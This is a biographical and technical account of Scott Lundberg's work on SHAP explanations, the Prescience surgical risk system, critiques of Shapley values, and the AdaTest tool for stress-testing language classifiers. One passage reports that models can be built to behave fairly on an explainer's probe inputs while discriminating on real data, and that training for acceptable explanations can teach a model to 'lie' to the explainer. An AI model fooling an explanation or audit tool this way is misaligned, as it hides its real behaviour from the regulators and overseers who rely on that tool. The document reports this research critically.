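# Scott Lundberg: career and work, from the University of Washington to Microsoft Research and after

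## Education, first job and doctoral research in medicine and biology

Scott M. Lundberg is a computer scientist known mainly for SHAP, a method and open-source software library for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. He developed it as a doctoral student at the University of Washington with his adviser, Su-In Lee. He then joined Microsoft Research, where he worked on testing language models and created guidance, a library for controlling their output. He later worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

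| Dates | Where | Degree, post or work |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | Colorado State University | B.S. and M.S. |
| Five years, exact dates unsettled | Numerica Corporation | Research scientist |
| Start unsettled, finished 2019 | University of Washington, Paul G. Allen School | Ph.D. under Su-In Lee |
| After 1 May 2019, month and end date unsettled | Microsoft Research | Senior researcher |
| Unsettled | Google DeepMind | Work on the Gemini models |
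| 2024 or later, exact dates unsettled | Microsoft AI | Post in the unit that builds Microsoft's consumer AI products and models |

Few of these dates are firm. The biography accompanying Lundberg's talk *Explainable AI for Science and Medicine*, which Microsoft Research (2019) posted on 1 May 2019, still describes him as a PhD candidate. A later news item from the Allen School calls him a recent alumnus and a senior researcher at Microsoft Research. On his website, under *Selected Projects*, he mentions his contributions to Gemini at Google DeepMind but gives no years.

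Most of his research concerns predictive models. A predictive model is a formula or program that takes in facts about a case, called features, and estimates something not yet known. For example, it might use a patient's age and the dose of a drug to estimate the chance that the patient's oxygen level will fall. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the model to past cases, sometimes millions of them, instead of a person writing it by hand. The result may be as simple as a points system that anyone can read, with so many points for age and so many for weight. More accurate models often pass thousands of features through thousands of branching rules. Such a model is called a black box because even the people who built it cannot tell by looking why one patient got a high score.

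### Colorado State and Numerica

Lundberg's earliest papers are on computing topics unrelated to medicine. The first one listed in *Scott M. Lundberg*, his entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp, is a 2006 paper on fast algorithms for graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A 2008 paper is about dividing an image into its parts.

At Numerica his work was closer to signal processing. Lundberg lists on his LinkedIn profile a patent for compressing "point clouds", which are sets of measured points such as terrain-height maps and laser scans. Numerica did the work with support from the US Department of Defense; the application dates from December 2011. Each point in such a cloud has its own margin of error, because a sensor measures some spots more reliably than others. Common compression methods either limit the total error, which lets one point be badly wrong so long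 as the others make up for it, or impose the strictest margin everywhere and waste the slack. Lundberg and his co-inventors looked instead for the most compact description that stays within every point's own margin:

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to |Ax − b| ≤ u at every point

Here b is the list of measured values, A is a set of ready-made shapes (smooth waves and single spikes), x is how much of each shape to use, and u is the list of margins. ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in x. Making it small drives most entries to zero, which leaves little to store. The problem loosely resembles his later one. In both, a short description has to stand in for something complicated, and someone has to decide how inaccurate it may be.

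In a 2021 interview with Podcast.__init__, a show about the Python programming language, Lundberg said he first used Python seriously at a research company that did much of its work in MATLAB, a commercial package. He did not name the company, but it was probably Numerica.

### The doctorate

Lundberg went to the University of Washington with a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. His adviser had joined the university in 2010, according to the Lee Lab's *CV* page, and her group applies AI to biology and medicine. He has described his doctorate as being in computational biology.

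The dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, collects four papers of which Lundberg was first author. Lundberg (2019) begins by observing that large data sets and cheap computing had made models both more accurate and harder to inspect. People in medicine had tended to respond by using simple models and accepting worse predictions. Some researchers had tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by carefully limiting how complicated a model could get. Lundberg instead kept the complicated model and built a separate explanation for each prediction. Two of the four main chapters present SHAP and its fast version for models made of decision trees. The other two are applications, one in cell biology and one in surgery.

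The biological work came first, with *ChromNet*, in which Lundberg, Tu and colleagues (2016) set out to infer which proteins act together on human DNA. They used 1,451 data sets from ENCODE, a public collection of experiments on the human genome. Each data set records where one protein, or one chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, appears along the genome in one type of cell. Together, the data sets covered 223 gene-regulating proteins, 14 kinds of mark and 105 cell types. The team divided the genome into stretches of 1,000 DNA letters and counted the signal in each, which gave a table of about 3.2 million rows and 1,451 columns.

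ChromNet links two proteins only if they still tend to appear together after accounting for the other data sets, a property called conditional dependence. Linking every pair found in the same places would produce far too many links, because if protein C recruits both A and B, then A and B will appear together all over the genome without ever interacting. For data of this kind, conditional dependence can be found by inverting the table of correlations, where a zero in the inverted table means no direct link. But ENCODE contains many near-duplicates, and two almost identical data sets account for each other so well that both lose their links to everything else. The team therefore allowed links between groups of closely correlated data sets, adding up the individual entries to get the strength of each group's link.

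The grouped version recovered more interactions from a database of known protein interactions than plain conditional dependence did, and conditional dependence recovered more than simple correlation. Lundberg and colleagues cautioned that the database is too incomplete to support strong conclusions about absolute accuracy. They also confirmed in the laboratory a previously unreported link between the proteins MYC and HCFC1. In the dissertation, Lundberg presents ChromNet as a problem of interpretation as much as of biology. Thousands of overlapping variables had made the network's structure unreadable, although researchers usually regard models of this type as readable.

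### Prescience and the warning light

SHAP grew out of a hospital project. Lee and Jerry Kim, an anaesthesiologist at Seattle Children's Hospital, proposed a system to predict hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen that can happen under general anaesthesia. Doctors associate hypoxaemia with cardiac arrest, infection and delirium. A clip-on sensor already shows the oxygen level continuously, but it detects a drop only once the drop has begun.

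Lundberg turned towards explanation because doctors needed to know the reasons for a prediction. He told Podcast.__init__ that this came up when the researchers talked to the doctors. Even if the system worked, a doctor who saw a red light warning that something bad might be about to happen would not know what to do. With only the light to go on, he said, "you just have to check everything." Lee recalled the same conversations in the University of Washington (2018) announcement of the system, saying that the anaesthesiologists were not satisfied with a prediction and wanted to know why.

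The system, Prescience, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in October 2018, and the dissertation contains the full account. The team used records of 53,126 procedures on about 36,000 patients at two Seattle hospitals, from May 2012 to June 2014. They counted any oxygen reading of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia. Before surgery, Prescience estimates the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in the procedure, and during surgery it estimates, minute by minute, the risk in the next five minutes. For the predictions during surgery, the model uses 3,905 features from the patient's chart, the monitors, the ventilator and the drug record, and the team trained it on about eight million individual minutes.

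The model is a tree ensemble that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The version for use during surgery has 1,242 trees, too many for a person to read. On the minute-by-minute task, its error was 32% lower than that of a simple linear model, so a hospital that insisted on the readable model would have had much less accurate predictions. For predictions made before surgery, with only about 42,000 training cases, the reduction in error was 6%.

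In one example from the dissertation, the anaesthesiologist's display shows that a 57-year-old patient with liver cancer has 2.4 times the usual odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes. It breaks the figure into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for shallow breaths, 0.75 for a normal pulse, which lowers the risk, and 1.2 for everything else. The doctor can act on the breathing in that time, but not on the patient's weight. The factors come from an early form of SHAP.

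To test the system, the team replayed recorded operations on a web page to five practising anaesthesiologists. Each doctor estimated the risk of hypoxaemia in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it, with Prescience's help on about half. Two groups of doctors got help on opposite halves, so nobody judged the same case twice. Lundberg scored the estimates by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked case that ended in hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than a randomly picked case that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

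| Prediction | Anaesthesiologists alone | Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes during surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The gains are large, and they held up both when Lundberg resampled the cases and when he resampled the doctors, though the second check is weak because there were only five doctors. The Allen School's *“Prescience” interpretable machine-learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) misstated the paper's result, reporting that doctors with the system could correctly predict whether a patient was at risk nearly 80% of the time. The paper's figure was an AUC of 0.78, which measures how well the doctors ranked pairs of cases, and does not directly measure how often a yes-or-no call would be right.

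The last column of the table shows that Prescience did better by itself than anaesthesiologists did with its help. This is awkward for the doctors, and somewhat awkward for the case for explanations. Lundberg notes that when the doctors moved their estimates away from the system's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The test also had no group that saw the forecast without the reasons, so the benefit of the explanations can't be separated from the benefit of having an accurate forecast. The anaesthesiologists had asked for reasons because they wanted to know how to act, but the experiment measured only how well they could forecast.

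There are other limits, most of which Lundberg acknowledges. The doctors were looking at recordings, without a patient present. They had between 3 and 26 years of experience after residency, so they may not resemble the trainees and nurse anaesthetists who give much of the anaesthesia in practice. The team also chose cases in which hypoxaemia was far more common than in ordinary work, occurring in about half of the procedures in the first task and a third of the moments in the second. The drops during surgery all came after ten minutes of normal readings, which made prediction harder for both the doctors and Prescience. On the full set of test minutes, which included easier ones, Prescience's AUC was 0.90.

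Even with a score like that, false alarms are a problem because hypoxaemia is rare in any given minute. With a larger training set of 175,000 procedures, the team could set the alarm so that 70% of its warnings were correct, but it then caught only 9% of the minutes that preceded hypoxaemia. When they set it to catch 44%, 70% of its warnings were false. Prescience was better at ruling hypoxaemia out. It could do so for the next five minutes at 60% of all time points, and it was right 99.9% of the time.

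The most quoted figure from the project is that Prescience could help doctors anticipate an extra 2.4 million episodes a year in the United States. This extrapolation assumes that doctors now foresee 15% of episodes, that the system would raise this to 30% as in the replayed cases, and that the same holds across 30 million operations a year. Together, these figures imply about 16 million episodes a year. Doctors might not be able to prevent every episode they anticipate. About 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control, which suggests that early action would help in a good share of cases, but only a trial during live operations could show how many.

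Lundberg called for such trials before any deployment, and the university acknowledged in its announcement that the system was not ready for operating rooms. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed work up to March 2026 and found that machine learning models consistently outperform conventional scoring tools but remain largely unused at the bedside.

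### When treatment looks like danger

In one of the dissertation's examples, the explanation unexpectedly showed that succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant, raised the predicted risk of hypoxaemia. Anaesthesiologists in those hospitals gave the drug to patients whose airway they expected to be difficult, so Lundberg thinks it was a sign of a difficult airway rather than a cause of hypoxaemia. He suggested labelling such features on the display before doctors used the system in practice, and warned that a feature can be important to a prediction without causing the outcome.

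He gave a more general version on Podcast.__init__. A doctor gives a patient a treatment that lowers their risk, but only because something about the patient is worrying. A model trained on the records picks up two signals from that entry: the effect of the drug and what Lundberg called "doctor concern". The concern is much the stronger signal, so the model's estimate of the risk rises when the patient receives the treatment. That estimate can be perfectly accurate as a forecast but is dangerous as a guide to action, and in Lundberg's view nobody would find out without looking inside the model. He said that using the model to find the best way to make this patient look healthy would lead to not treating them.

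## How SHAP works, how it spread and what its critics say

To find a signal like "doctor concern" in a model with thousands of features, a researcher needs a rule for dividing a prediction among them. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for a given case and its output for a baseline, giving each feature a share.

Suppose a bank's model gives a typical applicant, the baseline, a score of 500, and gives 600 to an applicant with a high income and no missed payments. The table shows the model's score as each of those facts replaces the baseline value, and the score the finished explanation would imply.

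| Facts taken from the applicant | Model's score | Score the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| High income | 540 | 560 |
| No missed payments | 520 | 540 |
| Both | 600 | 600 |

If income goes in first, it adds 40 points and the payment record then adds 60. If the payment record goes in first, it adds 20 and income then adds 80. The credit depends on the order because 40 of the 100 points appear only when both facts are present. Shapley's rule averages each fact's credit over the two orders, so income gets (40 + 80)/2 = 60 and the payment record gets (60 + 20)/2 = 40.

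These shares add up to the right total, but they simplify the model. Sixty points for income implies a score of 560 for income alone, but the model gives 540. Lundberg calls this kind of gap explanation error. The error is zero for a model that only adds up points, and it can be large when features interact strongly. On Podcast.__init__, he advised people who use explanations in high-stakes decisions to check it, for instance by taking the standard deviation of the discrepancy.

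### What was new

With more than two features, the same average becomes

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, M is the number of features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

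The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Before Lundberg applied it to models, Lipovetsky and Conklin had used it for linear regression in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used it to explain individual predictions. Lundberg came to it through LIME, a method his friend Marco Ribeiro was still developing. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that case. Lundberg tried some of Ribeiro's early work for the hospital project and became very interested when he saw how it connected to the older Shapley-based explanations.

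Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, worked out that connection. They considered explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

where φ₀ is the baseline output and each z is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is not. LIME's linear explanations have this form. So do those of DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee showed that a few assumptions from game theory leave only one choice of φ values, which they then called "expectation Shapley values". They also drew the first version of what became SHAP's best-known picture, in which red bars push a prediction up and blue bars push it down.

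The name SHAP came a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, listed six existing methods that fit the additive form and three properties that an explanation should have:

- Local accuracy: the baseline output and the attributions add up to the model's output for the case.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the case gets no credit.
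- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is known, its attribution does not fall.

Only the Shapley values have all three properties. The proof rests largely on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that Young's result covered methods such as LIME and DeepLIFT, whose designers had made some choices by rule of thumb. In *Explainable Machine Learning with Shapley Values*, a talk at an event run by the software company H2O.ai, Lundberg said that much of the theory was already in the literature and that most of the core contribution was in making the calculation efficient.

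In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. The score was 2 with both symptoms, 5 with either alone and 0 with neither. In another task, 52 people divided $5 among three men whose winnings depended on the best individual result. One man had answered five questions correctly, one four and one none. Shapley's rule gives each symptom 1 point, and gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. Lundberg and Lee found that the most common answer in each task agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods.

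Two toy problems are weak evidence about models with hundreds of features. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer complained that the cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP". The reviewer suggested a counterexample in which part of an image-recognition network outputs zero because the pattern it detects is absent. A person might give every pixel zero credit, whereas SHAP may give some pixels positive credit and others negative credit. The reviewer still favoured acceptance and later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns.

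### Making the calculation feasible

A model with 20 features has about a million possible sets of known features, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast for every model would also provide a fast way to solve many other problems that have no known fast solution.

Kernel SHAP approximates the values for any model by turning the problem into a regression. It draws many sets of features, keeps those features as they are in the case, and fills in the rest from baseline data. It then runs the model on each mixture and fits the additive explanation to the results. A mixture that keeps k of the M features gets the weight

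(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

With ten features, a mixture that keeps one feature counts 70 times as much as a mixture that keeps five. The weight is infinite for mixtures that keep none or all of the features, which forces the explanation to match the model at the baseline and at the actual case. In the loan example, the explanation must give 500 at the baseline and 600 for the actual case. The best fit under those constraints overshoots both single-fact scores by 20, which again gives contributions of 60 and 40.

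LIME runs a similar regression with weights chosen by judgement. On one decision tree with ten features, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's usual weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects. Kernel SHAP also gave steadier estimates than sampling random orderings with the same number of model runs. While preparing the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that economists already had an equivalent formulation.

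SHAP values for tree ensembles can be computed without sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented a fast exact solution in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, and Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) described the algorithm in detail in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Each split in a decision tree tests one feature. To find the expected output for a given set of known features, the algorithm follows the case's own branch at each split on a known feature. At other splits, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by how many training cases went each way.

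Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to TL2^M, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of end points, or leaves, in any tree. The fast version sends all the sets down the tree at once. At each branching, it updates the proportion of sets of each size that would go each way. It keeps the sizes separate because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. At each leaf it can credit every feature on the path, and the results for separate trees are added together. This takes time proportional to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

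The 2018 paper also shows why consistency matters. One tree gives a disease risk of 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, for an average of 20. Another tree is the same except that it adds 10 whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more there. Saabas's older method credits each feature only in the order the tree checks it. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first tree and 25 in the second, while SHAP gives it 30 and 35. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise in the first tree, the most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP.

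The 2018 paper also extended the algorithm to measure interactions between pairs of features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues named the method TreeExplainer in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) and applied it to three medical data sets. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2020. The researchers estimated that, for one kidney-disease data set with 333 features, sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for basic explanations of comparable precision, and more than three years for interactions.

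By default, TreeExplainer computes exact Shapley values for the averages it gets by walking down the tree, but those averages only estimate the model's expected output when some features are unknown. Even in this limited sense, exact values remain hard to compute for neural networks. *Verified SHAP*, published in May 2026, presents a method that computes guaranteed bounds on neural networks' Shapley values and can handle larger problems than earlier exact methods, but it reports that the method can be slow for some networks.

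### The package and its upkeep

Lundberg first wrote the code in Julia, a language designed for fast numerical work, and other graduate students persuaded him to release it. He moved it to Python and rewrote the slow parts in C or with Numba, a tool that compiles Python code. The chip company NVIDIA later contributed a version of the tree code for its graphics processors. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for building tree ensembles, also include the tree algorithm, so their users can get SHAP values without installing shap. *midr* (2025), a paper on a rival method, calls shap the most widely recognised implementation.

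Lundberg regards debugging as the easiest use of such tools. In his H2O.ai talk, he described a loan model that gave an applicant called John a 22% chance of repayment problems, against an average of 16%. Oddly, John's 46 years of credit history raised his estimated risk. When Lundberg plotted that attribution for all applicants, he saw that a longer history lowered the risk at first, but the pattern changed at around 35 to 40 years. The model had learned to identify people of retirement age, which a bank would not want.

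The same method can divide a model's error among its features. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, and swapped the labels of two rooms partway through. The mistake was lost in the normal fluctuations of the overall error but was visible in the error attributed to the room feature. The Allen School's *Seeing the forest for the trees* describes a medical use, in which explanations of many individual predictions revealed factors, such as high blood protein, that matter little across the population but greatly affect a few people's risk of death.

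Maintaining shap was harder than Lundberg had expected. Part of it read the internal structure of models built in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and broke when TensorFlow 2 moved that structure out of Python. He told Podcast.__init__ that maintenance took time away from research, and asked for people to take long-term charge of parts of the code. Others now do much of the maintenance. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) for version 0.52.0, dated 28 May, credit a rewrite of the compiled code to contributors with the GitHub names CloseChoice, daidahao and claude. With an earlier release, SHAP developers thanked several new contributors and said they were "eager to grow the pool of maintainers".

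### Baselines and correlated features

The proof that there is only one solution assumes a rule for what the model outputs when a feature is missing. Much of the mathematical criticism concerns the choice of that rule.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Lundberg co-wrote, gives the example of a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 if they record men as 1, even though the prediction is the same. An average baseline solves this, but it compares him with someone who is half male and half female, so users often average over many baseline cases.

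Lundberg answers that every explanation needs an alternative. Someone who blames a red light for being late is comparing it with a green light, not with a police escort. He advises users to find out what their explainer compares a case with and to make sure it matches the comparison they intend. This is sound advice for a data scientist, but it helps a rejected applicant less, because the bank chooses the baseline and could pick one that makes its model look good.

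Correlated features cause a deeper problem because the two common ways to fill in missing feature values can then give different results. The conditional approach draws values that fit the known features, so a tall person gets a plausible weight. The marginal approach ignores the known features and draws from the whole dataset. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional approach but suggested the marginal one as an approximation because the conditional approach is hard to estimate.

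Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, called the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP runs the model on impossible cases. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, mixing values from different cases will produce inputs where the product is wrong, and the explanation will depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Conditional SHAP avoids this but can credit a feature that the model never uses. Conditional SHAP's results also depend on what counts as a feature. Adding an exact copy of one feature changes the attributions of the others, even if every prediction on real data stays the same, so two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different results.

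Lundberg and his co-authors replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) that the marginal and conditional versions suit different purposes. They first trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they changed up to ten features to their average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one. They then took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the marginal one did.

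The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The marginal ranking was therefore bound to do well. The gene experiment is more informative, but it also weakens the case for conditional SHAP. A different linear model that spread its weights over correlated genes did about as well with marginal SHAP, and it took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

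The most commonly used packages rely on the marginal version, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes. More elaborate versions have not caught on, partly because they are slower. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of eight Shapley variants, left out causal ones partly because they could not meet the millisecond limits of working risk systems. The theoretical argument continues, and a July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still lists sensitivity to correlated features among the method's important limitations. *ShapShift* (2026) recommends always presenting all the factors in an analysis, since each one's attribution depends on which others are included.

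### Deception and misleading numbers

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that the impossible cases could be used to hide discrimination. They built models that discriminated illegally on data from real people but behaved differently on the artificial mixtures that Kernel SHAP uses, which made the explanations look fair. Lundberg replied on Podcast.__init__ that such attacks need strong dependencies in the data and someone who engineers the model to exploit them. This is reassuring for a team debugging its own model, but not for a regulator inspecting a company that has a reason to hide how its model works.

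Lundberg thought the problem could also arise without an attacker. "You're incentivizing your model to lie", he said of training a model to produce acceptable explanations as well as accurate predictions. If the two goals conflict, the easiest solution may be to satisfy the explainer while still using the forbidden information.

Kumar and colleagues also showed that SHAP values can be uninformative for some models even when features are independent. If a model multiplies features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the feature's size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, each gets 0.5. In their other example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an attribution of +2 and might conclude that a higher x would help, but the score is already at its maximum. Lundberg accepts that SHAP is the wrong tool for finding what a person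 should change. To deal with strong interactions, he recommends checking the explanation error, which would be large in the multiplication example.

More recent work has extended this criticism. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that a feature can raise the output in some contexts and lower it in others, so its attribution can be near zero even though it influences the decision. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) treats the additive form as a limitation and proposes a nonlinear alternative.

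Other critics use a definition from logic, under which a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that accounts for the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which exact Shapley values are zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Better computation cannot fix this, because these values are already exact. The proofs show that a high average effect differs from logical relevance, so a user who reads a SHAP chart as a list of relevant features can be wrong. They do not show that Shapley values fail to do what they are designed to do, which is to average a feature's effect over many cases in which only some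 features are known.

Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's charts but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They also cite a study by Hilde Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Lundberg has said that such results can depend on a subtle detail of presentation, which makes it hard to know what they show about explanations in general. He may be right, but the evidence in SHAP's favour is also hard to generalise from. Lundberg and colleagues found that Shapley-based methods matched human intuition in all 12 scenarios they tried, but those scenarios were all based on simple models.

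### The case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that people should design interpretable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further. It doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box and notes that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

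Lundberg agrees with much of this. In the H2O.ai talk he said that an interpretable model, if accurate enough, is probably the cleanest solution, and he told data scientists to test whether they really needed anything more complex. Among other things, he suggested a tree ensemble in which each tree makes only one split, so that features cannot interact. He disagrees with Rudin when an interpretable model is less accurate, as it was in the minute-by-minute version of Prescience, and he argues that a model can be too simple to interpret properly.

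His evidence for the second point is a simulation in which he and his colleagues generated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then gradually made the effect of body mass index more curved. Because a linear model cannot fit a curve, it began to put weight on irrelevant features. This made its coefficients misleading, even at levels of curvature where it was still as accurate as a tree ensemble.

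This is a good argument against trusting linear models just because they are short. It does not refute Rudin, because other kinds of model are also interpretable. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the results, so it could have captured the bend in the effect of body mass index without any explanation error. Lundberg recommends such models, which his Microsoft colleague Rich Caruana works on.

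## Microsoft Research: testing language models, and his views on explanation

Lundberg became Caruana's colleague in 2019 and was a senior researcher at Microsoft Research by the time of his H2O.ai talk late that year. Microsoft's biography of him for a design event also lists him as an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington, his old university.

Caruana was working with Harsha Nori, a Microsoft engineer, on software for readable models. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe a Python package that offers two kinds of tool through one interface: models that people can read directly, and explainers for models that they can't. Its best-known readable model is the Explainable Boosting Machine, a generalised additive model. In its simplest form its output is

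f(x) = β₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + h_M(x_M)

where β₀ is a constant and each h is one feature's curve. SHAP belongs on the other side of the package, among the explainers for black boxes. The two sides fit together well because both give each feature a number and the numbers add up to the prediction, and Lundberg told Podcast.\_\_init\_\_ that he had discussed a shared data format with the InterpretML developers. The AI Show's *The Science Behind InterpretML*, a Microsoft video, presents SHAP as part of the research that powers the package. Researchers still build on the readable side: *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) proposes additions to the Explainable Boosting Machine and describes its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's.

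Marco Ribeiro, the friend who had created LIME, also worked at Microsoft Research. He became Lundberg's main collaborator as Lundberg moved from explaining models to finding and fixing their errors.

### AdaTest

By 2021 Lundberg was working mostly on language models, "finding errors in them, and using them against each other", as he put it on Podcast.\_\_init\_\_. When a system misread a sentence, he still used SHAP to check that the words he suspected were driving the mistake. But someone had to find the sentence first, and people are slow at inventing sentences that break a well-tested product.

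In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used a language model for that job. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) They contributed equally and drew lots for the order of their names. Each test in their tool, AdaTest, pairs a piece of text with an expectation about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative, should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test gets a failure score, such as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

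The user starts with a few tests on one topic, which the classifier may well pass. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, with the highest-scoring ones towards the end, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 generates between 25 and 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs them all through the classifier, sorts them by failure score and shows the user the top few. The user discards the invalid ones, such as "I am tired of being silenced", which really is negative. The valid ones go into the topic or a new subtopic and are used in the next prompt.

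Repeating this leads from tests the model passes to tests it fails. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial classifier gave a zero probability of being positive. Over three more rounds of suggestions, about pizza, Thai escargot and eggs, the probability it wrongly gave to "positive" rose to 0.28, 0.6 and 0.94. The last score was for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ribeiro and Lundberg ran two user studies. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and the autocomplete of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They had eight minutes per task and used either AdaTest or CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer with AdaTest only once, and by a single test. CheckList was Ribeiro's earlier work, and the researchers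 gave it a matching interface, so the comparison was reasonably fair to it.

The second study had 24 participants with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, would wrongly call toxic. They found failures at ten times the rate with AdaTest as with an interface that only showed the score as they typed. However, they always used AdaTest second, after five minutes in which they could learn Perspective's weak points. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that this practice increased the rate by a factor of at most 2.5, which would still leave at least a fourfold gain. They also found that when people wrote on behalf of the other political side, independent raters from that side accepted their statements half as often, so testers still need to know what a member of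 the group would say, even when a language model supplies the sentences.

Fixing one bug can introduce another. When the researchers retrained a classifier on neutral statements about immigration that it had labeled negative, it began to label nearly everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". AdaTest therefore has an outer loop of fixing the model, testing it again, and fixing whatever the first fix broke. To test this loop, the researchers repaired six topics in each of two models, using either CheckList examples or three to four rounds of AdaTest on average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers afterwards.

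| Test data | Original model | Repaired with CheckList | Repaired with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, familiar data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, harder outside data | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, familiar data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder outside data | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The AdaTest repairs slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data and raised it much more on the harder sets. The CheckList repairs made the duplicate-question model much worse on the harder set and barely helped the sentiment model. A single round of AdaTest tended to cause failures in other topics, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the retesting.

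The most practical evidence comes from a team building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* reports that after three months of work, including tests with CheckList and extra training data from GPT-3, the model had an F1 score of 0.66. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are real tasks with the share of real tasks that the model flags; 1 is perfect.) After about four hours with AdaTest, it scored 0.77 on the same unseen data. This is only one team, and it already knew its problem well. But it had been using the same GPT-3 for the same purpose, so the gain probably came from the method. None of these results measures how many bugs were left. AdaTest can find only failures that the language model proposes and the user recognises, and Microsoft says the loop does not guarantee that no further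 shortcuts remain.

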